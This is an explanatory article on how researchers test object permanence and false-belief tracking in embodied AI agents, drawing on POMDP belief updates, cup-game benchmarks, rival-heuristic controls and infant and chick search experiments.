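# Testing whether embodied agents track hidden state and other agents' beliefs

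## Hidden objects and false beliefs: what is being tested

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts from a position in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot arm with a camera or a character that a program steers through a simulated house. At any moment, most of the agent's surroundings are out of view. A mug may be behind the kettle, a drawer may be shut, and a person who left ten minutes ago may not know that someone has since emptied the drawer. The hidden state of the environment consists of the facts that matter for action but are missing from the agent's current observation. Researchers test whether agents keep track of hidden objects and of other agents' false beliefs about those objects. Many of the tests come from psychologists who study infants and animals, which cannot answer questions, so experimenters have to rely on their behavior.

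*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) defines the category more broadly, as any AI system with a visual, virtual or physical form, including avatars and wearable devices as well as robots. The tests depend on the agent having a position, because its position puts some things out of view.

### Three cups and a block

Suppose a robot's camera shows a person putting a block under the left of three identical opaque cups. Given the robot's information, the probabilities that the block is under the left, middle and right cups are (1, 0, 0). Then something blocks the camera for a few seconds. The robot has learned that at such moments the person swaps the left and middle cups half the time. When the view clears, the table looks the same, but the probabilities are now (0.5, 0.5, 0). The robot lifts the middle cup and finds nothing, so the probabilities return to (1, 0, 0), although it never looked under the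 left cup.

Such a list is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done so far. "Belief" here is a statistical term and does not imply conscious conviction.

The last step in the example depends on object permanence, which means treating an object as still existing, in a definite place, while it is out of view. The list (0.5, 0.5, 0) describes one block in one of two places, so an agent that lifts the middle cup and finds nothing can infer that the block is under the left cup. An agent that dropped the block from its records once the cup covered it would learn only that the middle cup is empty.

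Knowing that a hidden object still exists and following it when it moves are different demands, but researchers do not always distinguish them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) defines object permanence as "the capacity to track occluded objects", which covers both. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) separates them by showing rendered videos of the cup game to vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. On clips with no swaps, most of the models, which date from early 2026 or before, named the right cup nearly every time. Accuracy fell sharply with one swap and soon dropped to chance with more. But a model that Liu and Lee fine-tuned to write out the ball's path before answering scored above 90%, so the failure is not inherent to all vision-language models. Success on the no-swap clips does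 not establish that a model represents a ball under a cup, because the opening frames show where the ball goes and a model can pass by repeating that location.

A second observer, Ana, has watched the table from the start and also believes the block is under the left cup. She leaves the room, and while she is away the person swaps the left and middle cups, this time in full view of the robot's camera. The robot now needs two records. Its record of where the block is becomes (0, 1, 0), but its record of where Ana thinks the block is stays at (1, 0, 0), because she doesn't know about the swap. Ana now has a false belief, and when she comes back for the block she will lift the left cup. A robot that kept only the record of the block's location would expect her to lift the middle one.

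False-belief tests, such as the Sally-Anne task for children, use this difference in predicted behaviour. If Ana had stayed and watched the swap, both records would be (0, 1, 0), so a correct prediction of her next move would not show which record the robot had used.

An agent can recognize that someone's belief is false without knowing the truth itself. *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark set in simulated homes, includes scenes in which someone carries an object from the kitchen fridge to the bedroom while the only camera stays in the kitchen. The agent can infer that the object is gone, but not where it went. In the benchmark, the correct response is to tell another person, who returns still expecting to find the object in the fridge, that it has moved.

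### The formal version

The standard description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, carried it over from operations research to AI planning. It has six parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the environment (here, the three positions of the block);
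- A, the set of actions open to the agent (wait, lift the left cup, and so on);
- P(s' | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s' if it is in state s and the agent takes action a;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(o | s', a), the probability of receiving observation o if action a has led to state s'.

"Partially observable" means that the agent receives o but never s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

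Let b(s) be the probability that the agent's belief state gives to state s. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, its new belief state b' follows from Bayes' rule:

b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over every state s in S, and ∝ means "proportional to". The agent computes the right-hand side for each s' and divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

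*Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou et al., 2025) splits the update into two steps. The sum predicts where things will be before new evidence arrives, and the factor O then corrects that prediction. In the cup example, the robot waits while its view is blocked. A block that was on the left has a probability of 0.5 of staying there and 0.5 of ending up in the middle, so the prediction is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Three upright cups look the same wherever the block is, so the correction changes nothing. The robot then lifts the middle cup. This doesn't move the block, so the prediction is still (0.5, 0.5, 0). The observation "empty" has probability 1 if the block is on the left, 0 if it is in the middle and 1 if it is on the right. Multiplying gives (0.5, 0, 0), and dividing by the total of 0.5 gives (1, 0, 0). If the camera missed an uncovered block one time in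 ten, the middle entry would be 0.05 instead of 0 before dividing, and the result would be about (0.91, 0.09, 0).

The correction depends on what the agent could have seen. If a hand blocks the view of the spot under the raised cup, the camera image would be the same in every state, so the belief should stay at (0.5, 0.5, 0). In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robot memory: when a place is out of view, not seeing an object there is no evidence that the object has gone.

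Not seeing something can be strong evidence when the view is clear. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is a goal that the robot would recognise on arrival, and the other three look alike. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to each of those three. It then tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it had started in the second square, it would probably have reached the goal. It does not see the goal, so that starting point becomes unlikely, and its probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, become (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After another eastward move without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the last square rises to 0.736.

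Kaelbling and colleagues also note that a correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the agent's past would help it choose better, and that the most probable state alone is not sufficient. For example, beliefs of (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.99, 0.01, 0) both favour the left cup, but a robot with the first belief and only one chance to grab the block does well to look first.

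The same scheme can represent Ana's belief if the state includes it. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish tracking what the world is like from tracking what others think it is like, and they extend the POMDP by adding the agents' memories to the physical state. In the cup example, each state becomes a pair made up of the block's position and the position where Ana believes it is. The robot starts with all its probability on (left, left). The swap in her absence moves that probability to (middle, left), whereas a swap in her presence would have moved it to (middle, middle). If the door was ajar and there was a 25% chance she saw the swap, the robot should put 0.75 on (middle, left) and 0.25 on (middle, middle). The number of states grows quickly as observers are added. Three positions give nine pairs with one observer and 27 combinations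 with two, even if every observer is certain of a single position.

### Acting well without computing a belief

Few working agents carry out this update. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) points out that computing an exact belief requires a known model of the environment and is generally intractable when the state space is very large or continuous. A robot in a kitchen doesn't know the true P or O, so it can't compute an exact belief.

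An agent often does not need to represent probabilities to act optimally when part of the state is hidden. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent may listen before opening one. Each listen points to the correct side with probability 0.85. The best policy is to keep listening until one side has been indicated two more times than the other, which an agent can do with a small counter. But a lead of two is only right for that version of the puzzle. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five.

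Robots use shortcuts like this. Gao and colleagues describe DynaMem, a memory that keeps each object at the place where the robot last saw it until the depth camera shows that place to be empty. In rooms where objects move about, a robot using DynaMem fetched and placed them successfully 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map. With the three cups, a memory like this would keep (1, 0, 0) through the unseen swap and be wrong half the time.

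Training can also produce something close to a belief state that nobody programmed. A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers from one time step to the next as its memory. Lambrechts and colleagues trained such networks by reward on small problems where they could calculate or approximate the correct belief. Over training, the memory came to share more information with the belief about variables that mattered for reward, and less with the belief about variables that did not. (Papers on these networks call the memory itself the "hidden state", an unrelated use of the phrase.)

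Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, compared how two agents behaved in a corridor with a goal at one end. The main agent had two runs, and it searched for the goal on the first and went straight to it on the second. They wiped the comparison agent's memory between runs but then told it which end was correct, and it did equally well. They conclude that the main agent's memory carries a belief about where the goal is, but in such a simple corridor, a stored instruction to turn left would produce the same result.

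*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), however, proves that an agent which is close to optimal across a wide enough range of goals must contain knowledge of its environment, and that an outsider can approximately reconstruct that knowledge by querying the agent. The theorem covers only general agents, so a robot that has passed one cup test may still be running the equivalent of the tiger counter.

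### The systems under test

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward which actions to take, usually in a simulator. The Animal-AI Environment of Voudouris and colleagues places these agents in an arena with walls, ramps and tunnels, modelled on an animal laboratory. In one task, the agent cannot move while a green sphere that earns a reward drops behind a wall. The platform comes with more than 12,000 object-permanence tasks, so an experimenter can vary the layout far more than with a parrot or a toddler.

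A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to movements. Developers build one by training a pretrained vision-language model further on robot data. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model from Google DeepMind. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that most of these policies take in only the current images, the instruction and usually the current positions of the robot's joints. In the cup test, once identical cups cover the table, "block on the left" and "block in the middle" give such a policy the same input. It must therefore choose among its actions with the same probabilities in both cases, unless a stray cue, such as the resting position of the arm, reveals where the block is. Some newer models have memory. MemER, for example, stores selected camera frames and can use them in tasks that require several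 minutes of recall.

Language models and vision-language models can also act in a simulated house by choosing actions such as "walk", "open" or "grab". These settings suit tests of whether a model tracks other agents' beliefs, because characters can leave a room, talk and know things that others do not. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 household tasks in which several agents must cooperate with private information and limited communication.

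A world model predicts how a scene will develop, often given a proposed action, and a video world model does this from video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) includes a test in which three coloured balls pass out of sight and the model has to generate the rest of the clip. All three should reappear in the same lanes and colours. Such a model can be part of an agent but is not itself an agent, because it predicts but does not choose actions. A robot may use one to compare plans, but Gao and colleagues note that a policy can also act without one. A video model's good score is therefore relevant to a robot's behaviour only if the robot uses that model. Cifuentes uses "world model" more loosely, to mean knowledge of the environment that is implicit in an agent's choices and need not be stored in a separate component.

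### Three kinds of evidence

One kind of evidence is the agent's choices, such as which cup it lifts or whether it warns Ana. This approach goes back to Piaget's search tasks for infants. Another is surprise, which researchers measure by comparing responses to possible and impossible events. Baillargeon did this with infants in the drawbridge study, and researchers now do it with a model's prediction errors. A third is the model's internal representations. For example, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, check whether a video model's prediction for a hidden region is closer to a scene with the ball or to one without it.

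Not every system can supply all three. A video world model on its own does not search, and a vision-language-action model that outputs only movements gives experimenters no prediction error to measure.

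## Stating the claim and ruling out rival explanations

Suppose the robot lifts the correct cup in 27 of 30 trials. A tester could claim that the robot passes this cup test, that it can track hidden objects, or that it keeps a record of the block's position and acts on that record. The 27 successes do not support these claims equally well. Before the first trial, the tester should write down what a pass would show and which simpler rules would produce the same score.

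### From a score to a claim

From weakest to strongest, the possible claims are:

1. The agent succeeds on this task. A score well above guessing on fresh trials is enough.
2. The agent succeeds across tasks that share only the need to track a hidden object. Cups on a table, a ball that rolls behind a wall and a mug in a drawer look different and call for different movements, so one shortcut is unlikely to work for all of them.
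3. The agent contains an internal record of the hidden fact. The tester has to find the block's position in the agent's internal activity, with controls to show that the probe did not work out the answer by itself.
4. The internal record drives the agent's actions. If the tester changes the record from "left" to "middle", the robot should reach for the middle cup.

Behaviour can establish the first two claims, but the other two are about what happens inside the agent. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the representations it uses to solve it. Two systems can give the same answers while representing the problem differently. A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. For example, a network may store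 the block's position and still send the arm to the wrong cup.

The agent's input also limits the claim. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) object in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that developers often give an agent information it would normally have to work out for itself. If a simulator supplies the coordinates of every visible object, a pass does not show that a robot could also pass when it must find the cups in a camera image.

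In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. AI researchers often neglect it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53% had some evidence of construct validity and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend measuring the components of an ability separately. For object permanence, this means at least one score for trials where the hidden object stays put and another for trials where it moves.

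### Rules that imitate tracking

A rival explanation is a simpler rule that would produce the same test score without the ability. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, gives the example of a toddler who, after the COVID-19 pandemic began, treated box-shaped objects as hand-sanitiser dispensers. At a real dispenser, the child's behaviour would have looked like understanding. Five rules come up repeatedly in tests with hidden objects:

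- Go to where the object was last seen. This works whenever the hiding place stays put, so the experimenter has to move it.
- Go to the largest occluder, meaning the largest thing that blocks the view. This works if only one thing in the scene is big enough to hide the object. Identical hiding places defeat it.
- Repeat a choice that earned a reward before. An agent that has often found food by going forward and turning left will find it again if the food rolls left. The experimenter should vary the correct side at random.
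- Read the answer from a leaked cue, such as a scratch on one cup.
- Try every option until one works. Counting only the first choice rules this out.

A task that an agent can't pass by following one simple rule may still be passable with another. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated task based on experiments with day-old chicks. A reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward then turns and ends up behind a screen. An agent that goes to where it last saw the reward fails, but one that heads for the biggest screen succeeds. In the paper's three-cup task, the hiding places look alike, so the biggest-screen rule is useless. But nothing moves after the reward disappears, so the last-seen rule works perfectly. An agent that passes both tasks therefore can't be relying on either rule alone.

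Leaked cues are harder to anticipate because the experimenter may not know they exist. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Melanie Mitchell recounts the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. A person who hides a block and then stands in front of the robot could reveal the block's location in a similar way.

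Models can also pass video tests without tracking hidden state. The Perception Test, a collection of real recordings, includes 189 clips of cup games, on which Gemini-3-Pro scored 80%. Liu and Lee inspected the clips and found that some cups were transparent and others looked different from their neighbours, so a single frame could give the answer away. Without those clips, the score fell to 36%. On the 65 clips with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it was 31%, slightly worse than guessing. Another benchmark drew arrows on the frames to mark each swap, so a model could follow the arrows instead of the cups.

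Another problem with published tests is that their questions and answers may be in a model's training data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends keeping evaluation items private for this reason.

### Three policies and three cups

Some rival explanations make exact predictions. In the table below, the tracker follows the block perfectly, the last-seen rule picks the position where the block disappeared, and the guesser picks a cup at random. The baited cup is the one with the block under it. Any swap happens once, in full view of the agent.

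| Policy | No cups move | A random pair swaps places | The baited cup always swaps with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last-seen rule | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Guesser | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If no cups move, the tracker and the last-seen rule get the same score, and the guesser scores lower. Swapping a random pair of cups separates the tracker from both rivals, but the last-seen rule and the guesser then both average one in three, because only one of the three possible pairs leaves the baited cup in place. The tester can still tell these two apart by splitting the trials, because the last-seen rule is right only when the baited cup stays put. If the baited cup always moves, all three policies get different scores.

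But always moving the baited cup creates a new shortcut. An agent that receives feedback could learn to avoid the place where the block disappeared and choose at random between the other two cups, which would be right half the time. The same rule would score 33% with random swaps and 0% with no swaps, so the tester can detect it by mixing the three conditions in an unpredictable order.

Real scores also vary by luck. A guesser averages 10 correct choices in 30 trials, and its probability of getting exactly k right is

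C(30, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(30−k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of 30. Adding up the probabilities for 15 or more gives 0.043, while 14 or more gives 0.090. By the usual 5% standard, an agent therefore needs at least 15 correct choices to rule out guessing. A stricter 1% standard requires 17. Ruling out the 50% shortcut when the baited cup always moves takes 20, even at the 5% standard.

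These thresholds apply to one planned test. If a tester tries ten prompts on a model that is only guessing and reports the best result, the chance of at least one score of 15 or more is about 36%. The trials must also be independent. In a simulator without randomness, a deterministic policy makes the same choice every time the layout is the same, so 30 runs of that layout count as one trial.

Missing the threshold is weak evidence of inability. An agent that tracks the block on a quarter of trials and guesses on the rest will be right half the time on average, but it will reach the threshold of 15 out of 30 in only 57% of tests. Results on the 65 filtered clips from the Perception Test are similarly uncertain. The best model that Liu and Lee report on them scored 42%, or 27 correct, and a guesser would do at least that well about one time in ten.

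### When a capable agent fails

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what the agent manages on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child may fail a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Piaget concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. According to Mitchell, many later researchers think these infants do know, but forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

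A robot may also fail because its vision system doesn't recognise the cups, its gripper slips, or it never learned that the block is worth finding. Researchers who test chicks or primates can usually assume that the animal wants food and can walk to it, but Burden and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a trained agent.

Prompts cause failures too. Liu and Lee showed two Gemini-3 models cup-game clips with no swaps and asked where the ball was at the end. The models often named the right starting cup, then described a long series of swaps that never happened and gave a wrong answer. When asked where the ball was at the start, which has the same answer in these clips, they were nearly perfect. So the models had picked up the ball's position from the video and made the error afterward.

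A control condition can locate such problems by removing only the need for the tested ability. For the cup test, the obvious control is transparent cups. Suppose a robot retrieves the block in 60% of trials with opaque cups. If it succeeds in 62% with transparent cups, hiding the block makes almost no difference, and the tester should check the gripper or the vision system. If it succeeds in 98%, hiding the block causes most of the failures. Recording which cup the gripper touches first also helps, since a robot can choose the correct cup and then drop the block.

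Basic-skill tasks check the other requirements one at a time. Burden and colleagues' three-cup task has 359 versions with a hidden reward and 239 in which the reward stays visible. To reach the reward, the agent must cross a ramp and sometimes avoid lava, and it cannot turn back after choosing the wrong ramp. Another 521 tasks test whether an agent can approach a reward, use ramps and avoid lava. If an agent fails these, the three-cup task is not yet a fair test of its object permanence.

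### Testing the test

Even a battery with controls may miss an impostor. A tester can find out by scoring agents whose abilities are already settled. Burden and colleagues did this with O-PIAAGETS, a large set of object-permanence tasks for the Animal-AI Environment. One team invented 30 synthetic agents and generated their passes and failures on 2,188 tasks. These agents existed only as rules for producing results, so none of them moved through an arena. The team used four types:

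- Five reference agents set a baseline. One passes everything, others pass a fixed share of tasks, and one imitates random wandering.
- Eleven Achilles-heel agents have object permanence and a particular weakness. One of them passes 95% of tasks without ramps but only 10% of tasks with them.
- Twelve context-specific agents succeed on some types of hidden-object task and mostly fail the others.
- Two fraudsters have no object permanence and go to where they last saw the reward.

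Researchers can also write such rules as working programs. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares children and trained agents with random and hard-coded heuristic agents.

A second team, which had not seen the designs, tried to recover each agent's abilities from its results. They used Bayes' rule, treating the agent's abilities as the hidden state. Their model estimates the chance of passing a task by multiplying the chances of coping with each of its demands, then allows for some noise. It multiplies them because good navigation cannot make up for failing to see the reward.

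Most of these chances depend on the gap between ability and demand. For memory, the formula is σ(m − t), where m is the agent's memory ability in seconds, t is how long the reward stays hidden, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An agent with m = 2.7 has an 85% chance of meeting the memory demand after one second and a 21% chance after four. The team started with broad guesses about each ability, then used software to find which combinations made the observed passes and failures likely.

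Burden and colleagues call this Bayesian triangulation. One failure to find a hidden reward could come from poor navigation, poor memory or a lack of object permanence. If the same agent does well on hard navigation and memory tasks, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely cause. Unlike most statistical methods in psychology, this one doesn't need a population of other agents for comparison, only many varied tasks.

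The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. They did well with Achilles-heel agents, including the one that couldn't handle ramps. For that agent, the model's predicted probabilities of success on unseen tasks had a mean squared error of 0.060, compared with 0.240 for predictions using the agent's average success rate.

The model's errors came from what it left out. One context-specific agent could solve the cup tasks but not the other hidden-object tasks. The model had no variable for task type, and the cup tasks were the only hidden-object tasks without platforms, so its estimates indicated that the agent had trouble with platforms as well as with object permanence. For the 13 agents whose designs used only features in the model, the typical error in estimated object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 across all 30 agents.

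The second team wrongly judged that both fraudsters had object permanence. Going to where the reward was last seen solves every task in the battery except some of those based on the chick experiments, and only 36 of the 586 tasks with hidden rewards are of that kind. The fraudsters passed 99% and 94% of all tasks, but on the tasks where their rule did not work, one never succeeded and the other succeeded a quarter of the time. Hundreds of easier tasks hid these failures in the overall scores. Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tasks that reveal such failures. A tester can also report those tasks separately, and should run an agent that follows the last-seen rule through any new battery before trusting a real agent's pass.

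### What to borrow from tests of animals and children

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argue in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) that AI researchers should adopt the methods of comparative cognition, the study of animal minds. They reason that tests made for humans can give non-human subjects too much or too little credit, and that animal researchers have spent a century dealing with this problem. Clever Hans is their example of too much credit.

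Researchers made the opposite error with dogs. In early studies, an experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs, and that they did better on other tests. A robot policy trained to follow moving objects could fail such a test for the same reason.

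Mitchell adds that psychologists keep challenging one another's explanations, which she thinks AI researchers do too rarely. A 2007 study gave infants a simple choice between two puppets and reported that they preferred one that had helped another puppet up a hill to one that had pushed it down. In 2012 a different group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the puppet that pushed. The original team's lead author disputed that result in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

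*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) makes a serious case against carrying the tests themselves over to machines. It compares doing so to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. Test designers calibrate their questions on a particular population, and a score may mean something else outside it.

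The formal requirement is measurement invariance, which means that subjects with the same ability must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The Sally-Anne task could easily violate it. Most children first hear the story during the test, whereas a language model may have read many versions along with the answer. The model could then score higher than a child who is equally good at tracking beliefs.

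Sühr and colleagues mainly target personality and intelligence tests, whose scores depend on how answers vary across a human population. A well-controlled cup test depends less on this variation because it supports its claim by ruling out rival explanations one by one. But the usual list of rivals comes from work with children and animals. A machine might solve the task from arrows drawn on a video frame or from the resting position of its own arm, which no infant could do. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz also do not recommend reusing human tests unchanged, so their position is closer to that of Sühr and colleagues than it first appears. A tester can borrow the experimental designs and the habit of looking for rival explanations, but not the pass mark, and has to draw up a new list of rivals for each machine.

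The answer key for a test about other people's beliefs needs checking, whereas anyone can settle the right answer in the cup test by lifting the cup. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, two of which test reasoning about what others think. On average, the participants agreed with the benchmarks' official answers only 69.7% of the time.

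## Search tests for hidden objects

In a search test, the experimenter hides something the subject wants and scores where the subject looks for it. Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist, described a sequence of these tests for infants in the 1930s, and AI researchers still borrow from it. The sequence is useful because subjects that pass the early tests by following simple rules fail the later, harder ones.

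### Piaget's sequence

Infants behave as if they were tracking hidden objects well before they search under covers. *Object permanence in five month old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) summarises what Piaget saw between four and nine months. An infant who loses sight of a moving object looks further along its path. An infant who drops an object held out of sight stretches out an arm to get it back. Piaget thought it superficial to credit these infants with object permanence. The eyes or the arm may simply be continuing a movement already begun.

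In the first proper search test, the experimenter covers a toy with a cloth while the infant watches. The infant now has to start a new action towards something it can't see. But a pass is only weak evidence that the infant is tracking the hidden toy, because it could also succeed by going to the place where the toy vanished, or by pulling the cloth just because it likes pulling cloths.

The next test uses two hiding places, A and B. The experimenter hides the toy at A several times, and the infant finds it there. Then the experimenter hides it at B while the infant watches. Nine-month-olds often reach for A again, which psychologists call the A-not-B error. With one hiding place, an infant who searches where the toy was last seen makes the same reach as one who repeats what worked before. The second hiding place distinguishes them, because only an infant repeating what worked would reach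 for A.

The hardest test is invisible displacement, in which the object moves after it has gone out of sight. In the early dog studies, the experimenter carried the reward behind a screen in a container and emptied it there. The subject last saw the reward in the container, so searching where it was last seen fails. Piaget placed children's success on such tests near the end of their second year. A subject can still pass by searching wherever the container went. To rule that out, the experimenter can take the container behind two screens in turn and show between them that the reward is still inside.

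### Why infants search in the wrong place

Piaget took the A-not-B error as a sign that nine-month-olds have only a fragile understanding of hidden objects. In *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, Dunn and Bremner (2019) review several explanations that don't involve object permanence.

One explanation for the A-not-B error is memory. Ten-month-olds make more errors if they have to wait five seconds before reaching than if they can reach at once, and Piaget's account doesn't explain why a delay should matter. The psychologist Adele Diamond proposed that the infant must remember B and resist a stronger memory of reaching to A. But infants sometimes reach for A even when the toy is uncovered at B. Neither forgetting nor a belief that hidden objects stop existing easily explains this. Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues instead attribute the error to many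 influences on the reaching movement, including the traces left by earlier reaches to A.

Another explanation is that the adult misleads the infant. Experimenters smile, make eye contact and talk while they hide the toy, and an infant could take this as a lesson that toys belong at A. József Topál and colleagues found that 81% of infants made the error with a friendly experimenter. When the experimenter sat sideways and did not communicate, 48% did, and when a curtain hid the experimenter, 41% did. Dunn and Bremner are cautious about this result because, with two hiding places, random reaching would produce errors at about the two lower rates, and an adult who suddenly goes silent may simply distract a baby.

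Dunn and Bremner tested the idea on 48 nine-month-olds with a smaller change to the usual procedure. When the toy was at B, the experimenter looked at B, at A or midway between them. Few infants made the error when the experimenter looked at B. When the experimenter looked at A, infants made longer runs of errors. They also looked up at the experimenter, which Dunn and Bremner read as a sign that they had expected to find the toy where they searched. If that is right, these infants mistakenly expected the toy to be at A, rather than knowing it was at B and failing to control their arms. The adult may have encouraged this expectation, and the errors are weak evidence about whether infants think hidden objects exist.

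In the same experiment, an infant can pass without remembering where the toy is by following the adult's eyes to B. Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, similarly found his answers by reading his questioners' unintentional cues.

Dunn and Bremner also explain why a group average can mislead. In an earlier study by George Butterworth, infants as a group seemed to choose at random on the first trial at B. Over the following trials, infants who had started correctly stayed correct, and those who had started wrong stayed wrong. Similarly, if a tester trains several copies of a robot policy, an average success rate of 50% might come from copies that all guess, or from a mix of copies that nearly always succeed and copies that nearly always fail.

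Search tests can also underestimate infants because of the action they require. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, note that infants younger than Piaget's eight or nine months succeed on simplified reaching tasks. In one, five-month-olds remember an object's position and reach for it in the dark, with no cover to remove.

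### Chicks raised in a world where hidden objects jump

Unlike newborn humans, newly hatched chicks can walk around to look for things. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Experimenters can therefore test how chicks search without first training them to want a reward.

Wood and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For the first four days, eight chicks saw a single red virtual object moving about an otherwise empty room. Nothing passed in front of it, so the chicks had no experience of an object going out of view behind another. Testing began on day five. Whenever a chick approached the object, two virtual barriers rose from the floor, one on each side of it. In some trials, the object then moved behind a barrier. In the others, a barrier slid across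 to cover the object, paused, and slid back with the object still behind it, which is a form of invisible displacement.

The object then stayed out of sight for two minutes while a camera recorded where the chick spent its time. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct barrier when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did so when the barrier had moved. The preference was weak by the second minute. Only eight chicks were tested, but each started more than 700 trials, so the result for each chick is reliable.

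The second experiment used eight new chicks in two virtual worlds, four in each. In the natural world, an object that went behind one barrier was still there when the barriers dropped. In the unnatural world, it always reappeared behind the other barrier. The two worlds were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of these events over four days. During the test, the barriers stayed up. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the barrier where the object had disappeared, including the four that had never seen an object reappear there.

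Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learner that shapes what it learns from experience. The chicks showed object permanence before they had seen anything hidden, and they kept it despite contrary evidence. These results fit the "core knowledge" thesis in *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke and colleagues, 1994) that a few constant principles guide reasoning about objects from the start. They are hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that infants gradually work out object permanence by handling things.

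However, the last-seen rule is a serious alternative explanation. A chick that goes to where the object disappeared will choose correctly when the object moves behind a barrier, and will do what the chicks did in both worlds of the second experiment. Only the trials with a sliding barrier count against the rule, because the chick last saw the object in the middle of the room. But in those trials only the correct barrier moved, so a chick could have succeeded by choosing the barrier that moved. A useful control would also slide the other barrier out and back, without covering the object.

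Chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence, according to earlier work that Wood and colleagues cite. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, reports that despite the bias, young chicks have trouble using a ball's direction of travel to predict where it will stop. Chickens often do better when a test involves a companion, so a failure may partly reflect how little the subject cares about the hidden object.

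Unlike the chicks, a network that starts from random weights and learns from reward might well learn to search behind the opposite barrier in the unnatural world. Training copies of an agent in each of the two worlds would show whether its expectation about hidden objects comes from its design or from its training data. Wood and colleagues propose, but did not test, giving artificial networks a "prenatal" phase of training on internally generated patterns, modelled on the waves of activity that cross the retina before an animal first sees.

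### Three tasks in a virtual laboratory

The Animal-AI Environment lets researchers put a trained agent in the chick's position. Voudouris and colleagues describe an arena 40 units square, in which the agent is a ball one unit across that can turn and move forwards and backwards. Green balls give a reward and end the episode, while red zones, representing hazards such as lava, give a penalty. The reward shrinks with every time step. Experimenters can also turn off the lights.

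*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022) presents O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-Ai: GEneralisable Test Suites), the battery on which Burden and colleagues tested their synthetic agents. Besides the object-permanence tasks, the battery includes over 250,000 basic tasks that help to rule out other causes of failure. Three of its designs matter most here.

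The three-cup task, in which the agent must commit to one ramp, comes from a set of tests for primates. The "cups" are three walled areas, and the reward falls into one of them. The control version has transparent walls or no walls.

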